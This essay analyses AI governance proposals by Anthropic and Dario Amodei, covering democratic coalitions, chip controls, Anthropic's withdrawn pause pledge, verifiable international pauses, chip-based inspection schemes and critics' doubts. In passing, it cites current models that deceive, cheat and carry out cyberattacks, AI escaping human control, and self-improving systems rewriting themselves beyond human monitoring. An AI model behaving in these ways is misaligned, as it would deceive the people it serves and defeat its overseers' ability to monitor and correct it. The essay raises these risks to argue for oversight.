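As a commenter on Tegmark's essay observed, much of this dispute depends on whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who expects AGI to escape control has little reason to care which country builds it. Amodei thinks the danger of losing control is real but rejects first-principles arguments that it is inevitable or even probable, so he cares a great deal about who builds AGI first. Tegmark's alternative relies on governments holding back out of self-interest. They will do so only if they believe AGI would be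 uncontrollable, and their own companies may persuade them otherwise.

A lead is also supposed to give democracies bargaining power. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and says they are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage. *The Coalition*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), instead argues that the United States and China should ally against AI itself, as warring factions sometimes do when a greater threat appears.

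Anthropic is probably right that a country far behind has more reason to negotiate, but Chinese leaders may see the entente's terms as a threat to their rule. In 2024 Amodei hoped that AI services dictators could not block would help dissidents, and in 2026 he wanted democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". The June coalition would also require China to give up AI-powered repression before joining. Leaders who expect to lose power under the deal have good reason to keep building their own chips, and Anthropic's argument about leverage does not address that fear. The United States could offer to relax the controls in return for limits on training, but Chhabra told the Senate that relaxing them would come to look like strategic folly if AI progress continued on its current path.

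### Whether other countries would join

The coalition can offer its members resources that even rich democracies need from each other. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that no single democracy, including the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and that a group would be stronger if it pooled its power generation, capital and supply chains. An American-led group is already a partial version of this coalition. Its founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, commits signatories to shared prosperity and economic security and calls a reliable supply chain indispensable.

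Cheap Chinese models make membership less attractive. AInauten's *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, summarising reporting by Axios, noted that such models don't have to beat Anthropic's or OpenAI's if they become the default choice in many markets. The *2028* paper recognises this danger and so recommends that Washington promote American exports.

American policy may be a bigger obstacle. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported in July that the president's improvised licensing of frontier models was creating uncertainty at home and abroad. Government concerns had forced OpenAI to release GPT 5.6 in stages, and the European Commission was still negotiating for access to Anthropic's Mythos. If close allies can't count on getting the best models, countries with weaker ties have little reason to trust the offer. Membership would also make them more dependent on American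 companies without giving them a vote on what those companies build.

### The proposed taboo on state uses of AI

*The Adolescence of Technology* also proposes limits on governments' use of AI. Amodei calls domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda "bright red lines" that democracies should never cross, and would support new civil liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment against AI-powered abuses. He finds it harder to draw a line for fully autonomous weapons and AI-made military strategy, because democracies may need both for defence. He would use democracies' acceptance of their own limits as a precedent for an international taboo against the worst abuses. He would argue that in some cases large-scale surveillance or mass propaganda with powerful AI, and some offensive uses of autonomous weapons, should count as crimes against humanity.

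The taboo names some prohibited uses, but it is not a red line in the strict sense, because no fixed response would follow a violation and nobody would have the job of deciding that one had occurred. Making the abuses crimes against humanity would bring the proposal closer to a red line, since courts could then prosecute the officials responsible. Even then, the law would punish people for using a system and would not restrict the training of dangerous models. The June coalition could give the taboo some force by cutting off chips to any member that practised AI-powered repression, but Amodei does not say what would happen to such a member.

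### Whom the coalition could stop

In the test case, the coalition would not act against the American laboratory. Only the US government could halt its training run, under whatever domestic law it had passed, and a government that valued its lead over China would be reluctant to use that power. Allies could not use chips to pressure Washington without breaking their promise to share them freely.

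The Chinese laboratory would have fewer chips and might have to train a smaller model or wait longer. It could still start the run whenever it had enough computing power.

Decisions would therefore stay with national governments. Together, they could stop shipments of chips and equipment, but only a government's own laws could stop training or deployment. The controls would depend on who the buyer is, so a Chinese hospital and a Chinese frontier laboratory could face the same ban on a chip, while an American laboratory could buy any number of them, however dangerous the project. Countries that never agreed to the controls would be affected by them but would have no duty to stop building AI.

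## A slowdown that countries can verify

An agreement to stop both laboratories in the test case would need the consent of the United States and China, and each would want proof that the other had stopped. Anthropic began to support work towards such an agreement in June 2026, after withdrawing its own promise to pause that February.

### The promise to pause alone

That promise dated from September 2023, when Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous they could be, and set safeguards for each level. If Anthropic's models were about to require safeguards it didn't have ready, it would pause training until it had them. The policy allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

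This was the closest Anthropic came to adopting a red line for its own training, because it specified both the danger and the response in advance. But Anthropic itself judged whether a model had reached a new level, and it could rewrite the policy.

It did so in February 2026. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told TIME that stopping training would not help anyone, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead (*Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026). According to TIME, the new policy promises a delay only if Anthropic's leaders think both that the company is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

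Kaplan's reasoning resembles Amodei's argument a month earlier, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, that stopping AI is untenable because autocracies would keep developing it. Pausing alone may give the lead to someone less careful, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause matters most when rivals are close behind.

### An option to slow down

*When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for the Anthropic Institute, appeared on 4 June and mostly presents evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. In one regular test, a model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI system. Claude achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025 and a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

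Claude was weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic asked its models to suggest a better step in research sessions where a person had gone off course. The best model's suggestion was better than the person's choice 64% of the time. In a second set of sessions, where the person had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

Favaro and Clark worry that if models start building their successors, small faults could compound with each generation until people lose control. They therefore think the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". The Institute would help build systems that let developers confirm that others had stopped. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if such systems existed and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

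The condition reverses the 2023 promise, which applied regardless of what competitors did. "Expects" is also a forecast, not a commitment. Favaro and Clark say that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but don't propose answers.

On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development (quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the statement, which had 1,224 signatures at the time. The total later passed 1,300, according to the think tank IFP.

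Anthropic has endorsed the request, which its co-founders also support. But the request is for tools, and supporting it does not oblige a company to slow down once they exist. As first steps, IFP recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines on rapid growth in capabilities. It also recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on verification technology.

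### Global coordination as the third step

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei explained why he had come to favour slowing down. He thought the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Studying alignment risks in that year's weak models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn how such behaviour arises and how to prevent it.

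His plan starts with embedded evaluators and continues with common standards among companies in democratic countries. In the third step, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. Governments can attempt this step without waiting for the first two.

China limits how far the second step can go. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises the argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei fears that if democracies slow down more than that, the Chinese projects will overtake them, take the alignment risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and then dominate the democracies militarily.

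In May, Anthropic estimated that this lead was "at least several months". That is shorter than the extra year or two Amodei wants, so democracies would have to lengthen the lead first or persuade China to slow down as well.

Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never defines the lead. One country may have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and power stations. Without a measure of the lead, nobody can say how long a slowdown it allows. Bauschard also warns that Beijing could see an overwhelming American advantage as a sign that its chance to act was running out, and might move against Taiwan or American AI projects while it still could.

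The third step also conflicts with Amodei's aim of using pacing to preserve the American lead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He concludes that Washington needs a credible threat to bring Beijing to a mutual agreement. A threat might get China to sign, but a country that signs under pressure has more reason to cheat, so verification would matter even more.

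### Amodei's two answers on pausing

On 30 November, in the second pacing essay, Amodei wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

A week later he seemed more open to the idea. In a post on X on 6 December, he wrote that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause unilaterally (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*, 2026). But he would support "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China" (International Business Times, *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development*, 2026). He thought the chances of such a pause were very low, especially of keeping it in place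 for long, but wrote that "we should try".

He considered a global slowdown more realistic, and expected it to come from several sources. Democracies would slow their own companies through regulation. Chip controls, better laboratory security and a crackdown on distillation would hold China back enough to make that possible. China would restrain its own industry somewhat, because AI threatens the Communist Party's control. Negotiated measures, such as incident hotlines and a ban on "the most horrific military uses of AI", would slow things a little more. Most of this slowdown therefore needs no agreement with China, and only the negotiated measures would bind it.

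The two statements are compatible if the November one is about pauses that Amodei thinks governments could achieve. His first reason against pausing disappears if China pauses too, and a temporary halt would postpone the benefits without giving them up. "Infeasible" is also consistent with "very low", but "undesirable" fits less well, since he made no exception in November for a pause that everyone joined. His position changed most clearly after January, when he called even a substantial slowdown untenable. By September he was asking for one, and he said events over the previous few months had convinced him.

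His promise to stop if safe AI proved impossible is harder to reconcile with the rest of his position. His reason for not pausing alone now is that Chinese and American rivals could continue. Under this promise Anthropic would apparently stop alone, and those rivals could still continue. Anthropic would also decide for itself whether safe AI had proved impossible.

Part of the confusion comes from the words "pause" and "pacing". In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who writes on AI safety, comparing pausing to stepping on the brakes and pacing to declining to attach a rocket engine to the car. The AI Futures Project defines pacing more broadly, as moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability are developed in a given jurisdiction. Under that definition, a government that barred models above that level for two years would be pacing, though a company waiting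 to train one would call it a pause.

### How one country could check another

Anthropic gives three reasons why AI is harder to control than earlier weapons. Developers can hide training runs far more easily than armies can hide missile silos. The inputs are general-purpose, so owning them proves nothing. Anyone who continues in secret while others pause could take the lead. Favaro and Clark think that even detecting a violation, a lower standard than verifying compliance, would be much harder than with other technologies.

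A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs a lot of land and electricity. But it is difficult to know what its chips are doing. They can run a model for customers one week and train a new one the next, while the building looks much the same from outside.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a way around this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep records of every large training run, and inspectors could later check that snapshots from a sample of chips matched declared runs. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could secretly stockpile them. Inspectors would not need to take away the developer's data or models.

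*When AI builds itself* cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty as evidence that countries can verify an agreement on a complex technology. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1987 and gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors visited bases, watched the missiles being destroyed and kept a permanent watch outside a missile factory in each country. Favaro and Clark add that such verification systems and the trust behind them took decades to build, and that "we don't have that long".

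A pause in AI training would be harder to verify than the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Once the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed the missiles it banned, finding a single one would have proved a violation. Under a pause, countries would keep millions of chips for legitimate work, so finding chips would not prove a violation. The treaty also shows why it matters who settles disputes. The United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile and Russia denied it, but the treaty provided only a commission to discuss such disputes, with no judge to decide them. The United States withdrew in 2019.

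The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls Anthropic's idea "an extremely complex process of AI arms control" and argues that the race cannot slow down. It also warns that self-improving systems may rewrite themselves into a form that no human can read or monitor. That would be a serious problem for an agreement based on what models can do, because inspectors would have to test systems they did not understand. It would matter less for an agreement that limits computing power, because inspectors can count chips and operations without understanding the model.

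*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, is more optimistic. It examines several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions, and finds that states could verify many of them without speculative advances in technology. Existing hardware would be enough to verify some, while others would need major investment in developing and installing verification equipment.

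If that is right, the obstacle is mostly time and money, and governments should start building now, as requested in the July statement. But the slowdown Amodei prefers may be harder to verify than a complete halt, because inspectors would have to distinguish permitted work from forbidden work instead of treating any large training run as a violation. A rule like his proposed waiting period would be harder still to verify, because inspectors would have to establish whether engineers were using a new model to improve its successor or to write ordinary software.

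### Doubts about Anthropic's motives

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to pacing. Karpf doubts that they could do this even inside the United States. Bank supervisors have influence because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators invited by a company would either earn about as much as its staff, probably from the same funders, or earn far less and so eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen auditing Enron before the energy company collapsed.

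Amodei now wants a law making evaluators compulsory, which would address part of this problem. It would not satisfy the Chinese government, which has little reason to believe American evaluators who report that an American company has slowed down. An agreement between the United States and China would need inspectors whom both countries accepted.

Karpf also expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released a statement that called it "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also point out that Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. The signatories range from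 safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and include Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The Center had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

Amodei's defence is what he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic adopts a safety practice, recruits people who admire it, and asks them to explain their choice to the companies they turned down. Those companies then become more interested in the practice. He admits this works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. He says the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

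Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore drawing its rivals into two races, one towards safety and one towards superintelligence. That is a bad trade if Anthropic's safety standards are far too low, as Mowshowitz believes. Amodei concedes that a company can set an example without being first.

The critics' best evidence on a global pause is the February change, when, as competition grew, Anthropic dropped a rule that would have required a sacrifice. Its willingness to join a verified pause has not required it to give up anything so far, because no such pause exists. The six-week delay to its next model is a sacrifice, though a small one compared with stopping.

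### A watchdog and a hotline

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported in September that Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to slow down. Altman had described an institution in more detail than Amodei had. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. An international authority would inspect systems above a threshold of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict deployment. Companies, and then individual countries, could adopt some of its rules before it was set up.

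Demis Hassabis, who was then running Google DeepMind, told The Guardian in October 2023 that he favored a slower route. It would begin with a scientific panel like the one on climate change and might eventually lead to a body like the IAEA that audits AI systems. His proposal and the one from Altman and his colleagues both predate Anthropic's, and both leave out how the authority would deal with a country that refused to join. Still, Altman and his colleagues named an adjudicator and specified what it would enforce, which Anthropic has not done.

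Amodei may be moving in that direction. Yang Liang (2026) of the Chinese technology site DoNews reported in December that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, was pushing for a global system to regulate AI safety and hoped to secure an agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Amodei supported the effort, saying that no company or country could do this work alone. His support was general, with no indication of what powers he would give the system.

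The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that a mechanism of this kind should come first. Under Amodei's June plan, a closed group of states sets the rules and universal membership is a distant hope, but an engineered disease or an AI that escaped control would harm countries outside the group too. A group that excludes China also cannot verify what China is doing, even if, as Amodei could answer, a small group can act sooner.

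The two governments have taken one modest step. In September, around a state visit to Washington, the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei applauded the move in a footnote to the November essay. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it relies on each government to report its own failures and gives neither the right to inspect anything.

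### Both laboratories, by consent

A verified pause is the first of Anthropic's ideas that could stop both laboratories in the test case, the American and the Chinese, on the same terms. It would cover training as well as release, so the American laboratory could not keep training a model in private that it was not allowed to sell.

Both proposals depend on consent. *When AI builds itself* describes laboratories agreeing among themselves, while Amodei's third step relies on governments, which could use their own laws to enforce a deal at home. Neither proposal would give anyone authority over a country that refused to join or later withdrew. If China left, the American laboratory would also be released from the deal under Amodei's reasoning.

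The trigger is also undecided. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty caps computing power at a level both laboratories would exceed, so each would know in advance that its run was forbidden. Anthropic has proposed no equivalent. If American intelligence reported that the Chinese laboratory had secretly resumed training and Beijing denied it, the two governments would have to settle the dispute themselves while each laboratory waited to hear whether it could start again.
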